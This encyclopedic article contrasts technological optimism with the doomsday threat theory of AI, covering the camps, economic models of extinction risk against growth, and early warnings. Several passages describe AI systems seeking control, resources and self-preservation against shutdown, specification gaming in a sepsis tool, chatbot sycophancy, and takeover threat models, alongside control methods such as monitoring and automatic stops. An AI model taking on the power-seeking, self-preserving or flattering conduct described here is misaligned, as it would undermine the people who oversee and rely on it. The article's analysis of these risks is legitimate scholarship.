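# Technological optimism and the doomsday threat theory of AI

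## The two attitudes and the question that divides them

Technological optimism and the doomsday threat theory are opposed attitudes to the future of humans and artificial intelligence (AI). Technological optimists hold that AI, like earlier technologies, will on balance benefit people, and that people can handle its dangers as they arise. Proponents of the doomsday threat theory think that AI could end human life or human control over the future, and that this is likely enough that it should govern how people build AI. Opponents informally, and often with hostility, call the optimists "boosters" and the others "doomers".

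The two attitudes go by many names. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, an article on governance in the age of AI, wants to move beyond the opposition between techno-utopia and "doomsday theory" (末日论). In *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), a Chinese magazine piece on the "two polar views" of whether AI endangers humans, "threat theory" (威胁论) refers to the fear that AI will take people's jobs. Human Progress' *The AI Debate* traces the dispute to a disagreement about knowledge, in which some people see growing intelligence chiefly as a danger to restrain and others see it as a virtue to cultivate. The opposition is far older than computers. Ostroff, in *Humanity's Reactions to the Uses and Effects of Technology*, opens a textbook chapter on technological optimism and pessimism with Prometheus, the Titan who angered Zeus by stealing fire for humans.

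The disagreement over AI is largely about whether it is one more technology in a series or a new kind of thing. In its *AI* poll, Gallup asked US adults almost exactly this question, and they split evenly between calling AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" and calling it very different from what came before. *Conditional Values* (2026), a cross-country study of attitudes, found that people who believe in the benefits of science and technology in general also tend to judge AI favourably in most settings, though the strength of the link varies. They treat the past record of technology as evidence about AI, but someone who thinks AI is a new kind of thing will conclude little from that record until somebody shows that AI is like earlier technologies.

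### Basic terms

Much of the fear concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent told to "arrange my trip" would search for options, compare them, book and pay by itself. A program that only translates a page on request is not an agent in this sense.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine", which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises as a machine that dominates all human intellectual activities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the stage before superintelligence, but definitions of it vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses a demanding one, AI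 that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

An AI system is aligned when its goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, define alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want, but add that people dispute the meaning of "what we want". It might mean the stated preferences, interests or values of one user or of a whole society. They use "control problem" for the difficulty of getting a system to do what people want at all, which arises partly because nobody can spell out a wish fully enough to rule out every misreading.

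An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who discuss it often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific method for setting the odds, and that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and a wider collapse to others, so two people who quote the same figure may be forecasting different events. Estimates also vary widely. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

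### Four pictures of humans and AI

Each attitude rests on a view of how AI will relate to people. Wang (2026) reports in *Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era* that the Chinese philosopher Sun Weiping distinguished six such relations: AI as a new tool or servant, a friendly god, an enemy, a partner, a successor, and one half of a fused human-machine form of life. The debate is mostly about whether AI will be a tool, a partner, a rival (Sun's "enemy") or a successor.

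Dominik Schlienger puts the tool picture bluntly in University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*: "The computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand." In this picture, AI has no plans of its own, and the danger comes from the people who use it. In the partner picture, AI makes its own contribution, as a co-author or coach would, but people make the final decisions. Designers of AI systems seem to like the partner picture. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, counted 88 cases that treated AI as a collaborative partner and 69 that treated it as a bounded tool. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) combines the two as "tool + collaborator" and reserves ultimate authority for humans. Technological optimism usually assumes one of these pictures or a blend of them.

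Partnership with AI can look less reassuring to those who see AI as a threat, though. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, traces arguments that start from the same idea of AI as a companion but reach different conclusions. In one, the bond between a person and an AI deepens into love or committed partnership. In another, the AI replaces human partners, or its operator uses the person's trust in it to manipulate them.

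The doomsday threat theory most often assumes the rival picture, in which AI has its own goals and they conflict with ours. Humans are currently the dominant cognitive agent, meaning that their thinking and choices do most to shape what happens on Earth, and such an AI could take that position from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction, expects this of any superintelligence whose goals do not match human well-being. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) interpret MIRI as holding that such a system would seek control and resources, and could wipe people out on purpose or as a side effect.

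Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that these pictures and the attitudes go together. Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field labels the opposing cluster of beliefs "AI as uncontrollable agent". In this view, advanced systems develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and resemble a species more than software. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many experts hold them.

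That leaves the successor, an AI that takes over from humanity as an heir takes over from a parent. This counts as a catastrophe under the doomsday threat theory and to most people who expect it, but a few disagree. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls these few "successionists" and contrasts them with the former US congressman Brad Carson, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes the same movement, using the writer David A. Price's term "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline slightly overstates their attitude, since Landymore describes them as willing to create AI life even if it eliminates us, rather than hoping that it will. Some of them would accept only certain kinds of successor. In an interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026), Robert Wright and the AI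 analyst Dan Faggella discussed which traits would make a successor "worthy" and which kinds of succession to avoid.

Sun's friendly god and fused life form are also optimistic visions, but much wilder ones. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) criticises a similar dream held by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, in which technology extends the life of the body and finally frees the mind from it. Optimism therefore covers two quite different forecasts, one in which AI remains limited enough to manage and another in which it becomes immensely powerful and turns out well.

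### Capability, control and outcome

The labels are ambiguous because they combine three questions: how capable AI will become, whether people can control it, and whether the outcome would be good. A person can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are doomers who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they have great faith in what technology can do. Their pessimism is about control, and only in the case of superintelligence. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book, they describe themselves as far keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. They also worry less than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change, and think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

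In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, the Marxist philosopher Yuan (2021) is confident that AI will never rule people, but argues that under capitalism it does far more harm than good. In Yuan's view, AI has no purposes, creates nothing and does not understand what it is doing, so it amounts to "machine 2.0", an upgraded version of the factory machine. The harm arises because AI's owners will use it to replace mental as well as manual labour, widen the gap between rich and poor and build new weapons. Yuan expects socialist ownership to remove the great risks and leave small, manageable ones. Developments since 2021 have refuted the claim that AI cannot produce anything new, but the argument about ownership does not depend on that claim, because a machine under perfect control still serves whoever controls it.

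*Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (Xie, 2025) distinguishes what AI is capable of from what its outcome might be. Xie regards AI as a small technical domain within the much broader field of human automation and does not expect it to replace people as a new species would. Xie still fears that AI could destroy them, and complains that developers racing towards general-purpose AI neglect safety.

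The successionists are the reverse of Yuan's case, since they expect humans to lose control and do not mind. The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are also misleading when applied to views about AI's capability, because someone who expects little from AI may not worry about it for that reason.

### The camps in September 2026

People in public debate sort one another into rougher categories. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a mid-September guide by the news agency AFP, describes two warring camps and a cautious group between them.

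The people AFP calls doomers mostly come from AI companies, universities or both. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, and co-founded Anthropic, which now builds some of the most advanced systems. Critics call that hypocritical. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, led the warnings after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The physicist Max Tegmark organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky is further removed from the industry.

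AFP contrasts them with the accelerationists, who consider technological advance inevitable and fundamentally good, and who also make their fortunes from it. The best known are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The group also includes Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator and argues that safety rules would crush small companies, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. Accelerationists speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse doomers of fronting for firms that want regulation to hold back their rivals. AFP also places LeCun in this camp, who has spent years dismissing the existential warnings as overblown. OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle. All four talk about safety while they keep building, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon also work to keep regulation light.

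The scheme mixes forecasts with policies and interests, placing LeCun in the second camp for what he believes about AI and Tan there largely for what he wants from regulators. The middle camp's position was also changing as AFP wrote. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed. Many people suspected a business ploy. Samrat X and Sharma propose a further camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be fooling us and that AI may kill us. They are right that the two views are compatible, since a self-serving warning can still be true.

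### Those who reject the choice

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and exploited labour object to the whole debate, because they think the harms AI already causes matter more than either forecast. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as their example, comparing its research philosophy with a text by MIRI and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve every material problem. MIRI wants the world to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

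This position became widely visible through the 2023 pause letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures and angry criticism from people who were themselves working to reduce AI's harms. Bristow and colleagues collect the complaints. Critics said that people worried about extinction assign probabilities without evidence and don't explain how AI would cause it. They suspected that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI harm that would affect them too. They also argued that the topic diverts money and regulators' attention from people AI is hurting now, and that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound tremendously powerful.

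Those who fear extinction reply that nobody yet has a method for ensuring that an AI's goals are compatible with humanity's, and that without one, work on present harms may be futile. Some of them also deny that the two causes compete for the same money. Neither side wins outright. The critics' charge that recent progress was mostly hype now looks weak, but their argument about who bears the burden holds up much better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The point about corporate advantage is a fair warning about motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

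Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize all three narratives for treating AI's course as already fixed, which narrows what governments think they can do. This criticism fits MIRI and Andreessen better than DAIR, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject.

Bristow and colleagues go further and deny that any two camps could include everyone. They criticize the binary between present harms and extinction, which hardly involves technological optimists, but their argument applies here too. People also disagree about whether "intelligence" can be quantified, whether AI companies hold too much power, how far anyone can steer a technology and whether openly released models are dangerous, and their answers do not sort them neatly into two groups. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical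 researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Individuals can also be both optimistic and anxious. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety*, a survey of students at a Chinese university, found that optimism about AI had almost no direct association with anxiety about finding work.

Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into sides this way leaves fewer people who can make the other side's case credible to their own camp by unexpectedly agreeing with it, and that a dispute over evidence can then become partisan. They still write that arguably one of the root differences between the groups they study is how likely each thinks it is that people will build autonomous agents they are wholly unable to control.

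## How the optimistic case works

Technological optimists give four main reasons for expecting AI to turn out well. Technology has raised living standards for two centuries, and AI should continue the trend. People design AI, so it has no evolved urge to dominate them. Its abilities grow step by step, which leaves time to deal with each danger. Organisations adopt new technology slowly and can decide how much control to give it. Optimists also argue that if AI could prevent deaths, people will die while the world waits for it to become safer, which applies even to someone who finds the other reasons only partly convincing.

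Few optimists rely on all of these arguments equally. Andreessen relies mostly on living standards and LeCun on the design of AI systems. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based their case on slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. These arguments are not fully compatible. Andreessen wants AI to spread fast with little regulation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be manageable partly because it will spread slowly and regulators will monitor it.

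### Technology and living standards

Andreessen published the two best-known statements of the case in 2023. Shin (2023) summarizes one of them, the 7,000-word June essay "Why AI Will Save the World", as promising a utopia of shared wealth and very high productivity. The essay's main argument is that greater intelligence improves welfare. According to EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argues that people get better outcomes in every activity when they are better at understanding, combining and producing knowledge. AI would make everybody better at this, so it should improve almost everything people do.

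*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, adds an economic argument. Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, because rich countries' populations are starting to shrink and resource use has limits. On this view, AI matters more than other inventions because it helps people invent.

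Andreessen's position seems to have changed little since. His firm, a16z, reposted a conversation about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), on 1 January 2026. In the firm's summary of a companion episode, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), Andreessen still calls for open markets rather than regulation to shape AI's future.

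Economic history mostly supports Andreessen. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870, at roughly 2% a year. That growth would be hard to explain without technology.

But technology did not do it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which competition made work or products more dangerous until regulators stepped in, among them steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and they stopped competing to cut corners on safety once the law made them pay. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) also object to leaving institutions out of the account. In *AI as Social Technology*, they quote Andreessen's description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and criticise forecasters who expect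 it to dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. So the history supports optimism about technology together with working institutions, which is a weaker conclusion than Andreessen's.

A more basic difficulty is that we can use growth figures to estimate how much people might gain from AI they control, but not whether they will control it. Jones adds that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the same world where it raises living standards enormously. An AI that can only draft emails, for example, will neither cure cancer nor end civilisation. The more seriously someone takes Andreessen's hopes, therefore, the more they need a separate argument for safety.

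### Designed, not evolved

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. They argue that humans care about status and power because they descend from social primates that left more offspring when they won contests for them. AI has no such ancestry. Engineers give it its goals, so in their view it will want to dominate people only if someone builds that wish into it. Andreessen borrowed the point for the June 2023 essay, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along similar lines.

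LeCun and Zador begin by arguing, correctly, that being good at mathematics or planning does not imply a desire for power. Anyone who imagines a clever machine becoming resentful is probably thinking of humans. The usual reply is that an agent without this desire may still seek control as a means to its goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after someone has switched the agent off. LeCun answers that engineers can build in constraints that rule out such behaviour.

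That answer depends on engineers being able to choose a system's goals, which is less true of current AI than of ordinary software. Developers choose the training data and a measure of success, and training then adjusts the system until it scores well. It may learn to do so in a way nobody intended. For example, Epic, a hospital software company, trained a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That worked well in testing, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, but a warning is useless to a doctor who is already treating it. In real hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

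Chatbots offer another example. They tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, says the harmful effects of this tendency surprised most observers. Sycophancy and the sepsis tool both undermine the assumption that a system has only the tendencies its makers meant to give it, although a flattering chatbot is hardly trying to seize power and the sepsis tool had no plans.

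This would not trouble LeCun much, because he doesn't defend today's language models as the route to human-level AI. He proposes "objective-driven" systems, which would plan their actions to meet explicit goals while obeying fixed limits. The argument from design would be much stronger if engineers could build these systems and specify the limits well. For now, it describes machines that people could perhaps build, while the industry has put most of its money into a different kind.

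### Gradual progress

Gradualists argue that AI improves in steps, so weak systems will fail before strong ones exist, and people will learn from those failures. The design therefore does not have to be right the first time. LeCun often compares AI with jet engines. Nobody could have written a full safety plan for jet travel before the jet engine existed, and engineers made jet travel very safe by building engines, studying what broke and improving them.

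Narayanan and Kapoor draw on examples from computing, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes. Automated trading is thought to have played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed driving on real roads, and nobody could safely speed that up the way DeepMind sped up AlphaZero, which taught itself chess within hours. The cautious Waymo overtook rivals with worse safety records, among them Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which sold its self-driving unit.

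For this to work with advanced AI, though, early failures have to resemble later ones, people have to notice them, and there has to be time to respond before the next step. Above all, someone has to survive the failure and learn from it. Financial markets recovered from the Flash Crash, but those who hold the doomsday threat theory fear an AI failure that would leave nobody to add safeguards afterward, and they doubt that mishaps with weak systems would prepare people for it.

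Narayanan's team tested models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) reports that the models' accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here means whether an agent gives the same result each time, handles small changes, detects when it has failed and fails in ways people can undo. Narayanan uses the gap to explain why businesses are slow to automate. The gap is also evidence against the gradualist's hope, because a safety property fell behind capability even though progress came in steps.

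Some developers share the worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that slowing down to give humanity more time would likely be good if it could be done elegantly, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development continues at "breakneck" speed. Gradual progress helps only if it is slow enough for people to respond.

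Gradualists can reply that pausing would make the jumps bigger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if a pause stopped the training of new models while hardware and algorithms kept improving, the end of the pause could bring a sudden advance, and society would have had no practice in living with weaker systems. This is a good objection to a badly designed pause, but it doesn't show that people are learning fast enough without one.

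### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would still hold if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast in the laboratory, because AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, so it does not dismiss AI's importance. It describes four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn these into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations rebuild their work around them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners who tried to replace their big steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. Electricity's benefits took about 40 years to appear in productivity figures because owners first had to discover that they could send power wherever they needed it, then rearrange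 their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals and courts move slowly for good reasons, and much of what people in an organisation know is not written down where a model could read it. Drug trials take years even if a computer finds the drug quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to be strong evidence. The history of electricity is better evidence, although it is one case and AI does not need new wiring as electricity did.

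Slow adoption would not make AI safe by itself, so the essay has a separate argument about control. It distinguishes capability, or what a system is able to do, from power, the ability to change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capability will probably keep rising. But they think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power, and they offer a list of ordinary engineering methods:

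- giving a system access only to what it needs for its task
- stopping it automatically when it passes a safety threshold
- making its actions reversible
- using simpler, more reliable systems to watch the more capable ones

None of these methods of control requires AI to share human values. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use them largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. As more work is automated, a growing share of human jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

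Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit of what is possible.

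Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, disputes this last claim. He argues that evolution on the African savannah had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters, so humans shouldn't be assumed to be near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that Alexander is still thinking about biological limits, whereas they mean people with training, data and software. The clarification is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an AI could use the same data and software, and a human partner who adds nothing would only slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is already true in chess.

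The argument about control has gaps that they mostly acknowledge. They exclude military AI from the analysis, although armed forces compete hard and can't rely on customers to punish a careless supplier. They call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end with less supervision, and trust that the resulting errors will discourage this. Their evidence about slow adoption mostly describes typical organisations, which AI companies are not. Narayanan remarks in the 2026 keynote that AI researchers and software engineers have been the first to face the question of how to adapt. If the dangerous systems are those that AI companies use to build more AI, a decades-long delay in adoption by hospitals will not help much.

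In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework held even if this happened, since the obstacles to deploying AI lie outside the system. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. This looks like a limited concession, since he still denies that such a breakthrough would automatically bring superintelligence or put everyone out of work. He argues that a cure for cancer would need clinical trials and that no intelligence could forecast the weather a year ahead.

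Narayanan also argued that AI was nowhere near the great leaps of human scientific creativity. AI's mathematical discoveries in the months since have made this claim much harder to defend, but the point about clinical trials doesn't depend on it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that one can also accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economics and reject their conclusions about safety, because the two sets of arguments barely overlap. In May 2026 they answered a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but thought that its unpredictable new abilities in areas such as biology and hacking justified extraordinary government powers, including limits on what companies may release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recommend resilience instead, meaning that society should get better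 at withstanding attacks and accidents whatever their source. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

This optimism is conditional. Narayanan thinks that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a disaster, even if the AI were aligned, and says that preventing it will take hard political work. Someone who agrees that institutions could keep control may still doubt that they will.

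### Jones's model of the cost of delay

Even if a real danger remains, technological optimists can still argue that the risk is worth taking. Andreessen makes the harshest version of this argument in his manifesto, where he says that when people hold AI back, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder". Jones treats the question more usefully, with a simple mathematical model.

Society runs a powerful AI for T years. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a risk d of human extinction. If people survive, they stop and enjoy the level of consumption they have reached forever. The chance of surviving is exp(−dT), and consumption ends up exp(gT) times as high as it began. Utility, written u, measures how good life is at a given level of consumption, with death set at zero. Society chooses T to make this product as large as possible:

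exp(−dT) × u(final consumption)

Running the AI for another year makes people richer if they survive, but it risks everything they already have. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/d times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

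The optimistic case assumes a growth rate (g) of 10% and an extinction risk (d) of 1%. Jones chose the growth rate, which is five times the American average, to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and describes the extinction risk as "completely made up". With these figures g/d is ten, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption instead of six.

How long the value of a year of life takes to reach ten depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money. Economists call this risk aversion, because someone who gains little from becoming richer has little reason to gamble for it. With logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, however rich people already are. If consumption today is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption.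 It reaches ten when consumption is about 55 times today's, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The general formula is T = 1/d − 6/g, where d is the annual risk of extinction and g is the growth rate. Here it gives 100 − 60 = 40. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so a society with these preferences should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

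If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, utility becomes 7 − 1/consumption, which is 6 today and can never rise above 7, however rich people become. A year of life is worth 7 × consumption − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is just 57% higher than today. Society should stop after about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. At a risk aversion of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

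Whether the same 40-year plan is worth doing depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, its expected value is 0.67 × 10, or about 6.7, compared with 6 for never using the AI, so it is worth doing. With a risk aversion of 2, its expected value is about 0.67 × 6.98, or 4.7, which is far worse than never starting. Two people could therefore agree on everything AI will do, including the probability of extinction, and still disagree about whether to build it, with one supporting technological optimism and the other a policy much closer to what the doomsday threat theory demands.

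Small factual disagreements matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, even the society with logarithmic utility should shut the AI down at once, because the threshold is g/6, or about 1.7% a year. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold.

The result also depends on AI producing extraordinary growth, which many optimists do not expect. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk by the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks human bottlenecks will limit the gain to about half a percentage point, raising growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. If g in Jones's formula is that extra half point, the AI is not worth running at any yearly extinction risk above roughly one in 1,200. Predicting slow adoption therefore weakens the argument that delay would sacrifice a lot, because waiting a few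 years for better safety would give up much less if AI changes the economy as slowly as Cowen expects.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's first model, AI's only benefit is that it makes people richer. His second model adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and replaces the yearly risk with a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI. Jones then calculates how large that risk could be before adoption stops being worthwhile. In some versions AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In others it immediately makes consumption infinite.

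| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a cautious society with a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth raises the largest acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility is already fairly close to its ceiling. Longer lives raise the limit to 29%. In this model, extra years do not lose their value as extra money does. They also offset the danger directly, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life.

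This last step is open to challenge because, as Jones points out, the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. It does so because each person faces the same odds of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also prevents everything that would have come after, so they would accept less risk than the table allows.

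Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI provides. When Jones lowers the rate at which the model discounts later years, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The future generations at stake would also live longer, and in this version lower mortality makes the population grow faster.

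Bostrom takes the argument from medical benefits much further. He was one of the first philosophers to treat superintelligence as an existential risk, but his 2026 paper argues that people alive today may have good reason to want it fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he says developing superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation.

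In the simplest version of his argument, people now have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of extinction is x, launching superintelligence gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below about 97%. The limit is this high because of the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

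The 97% figure also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the result is less extreme. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year's work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. The wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%.

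Bostrom expects a pause to be most valuable late, once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely. They could then test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the paper's scenarios, developers should pause for months or a few years at that stage. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban. A company could pause alone only if it had a lead over its rivals, and he notes that such leads are now a few months.

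Other attempts to calculate the best timing give mixed support to the optimists. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But Binder also found that selfish actors would accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might encourage them to launch earlier and would not always make the world safer. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's first model to allow for pauses, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. After the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

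The surgery comparison also leaves out that a heart patient decides for one person, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody, including people who would rather wait. Bostrom agrees that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances even though he is 58, partly because he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

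Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who are already alive. When he introduced the paper online, he warned that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors, and that he had set aside the analysis that aims to minimise existential risk. He had taken that approach in a 2003 paper, counting everyone who might ever live, and found that even a very long delay could be worth it if it made extinction less likely.

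## How machines could displace human intelligence

Jones and Bostrom both assume a value for the risk of extinction in their formulas. Proponents of the doomsday threat theory argue that this risk is high. Their central idea, that machines could replace humans as the dominant cognitive agent, is older than the electronic computer.

### Early warnings, 1863 to 1965

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, signed "Cellarius", applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that machines had gone from the lever to the ocean steamship far faster than animals had evolved, and that people drove the process by keeping the useful designs. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what dogs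 and horses are to humans. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still proposed destroying every machine immediately, and said that if people could no longer do so, they were already enslaved.

The letter is at least half a joke, and includes a remark about courtship between steam engines. But Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly is serious, and it would no longer hold once machines could build other machines without human help. Butler conceded that this might happen, since people had an interest in making it happen.

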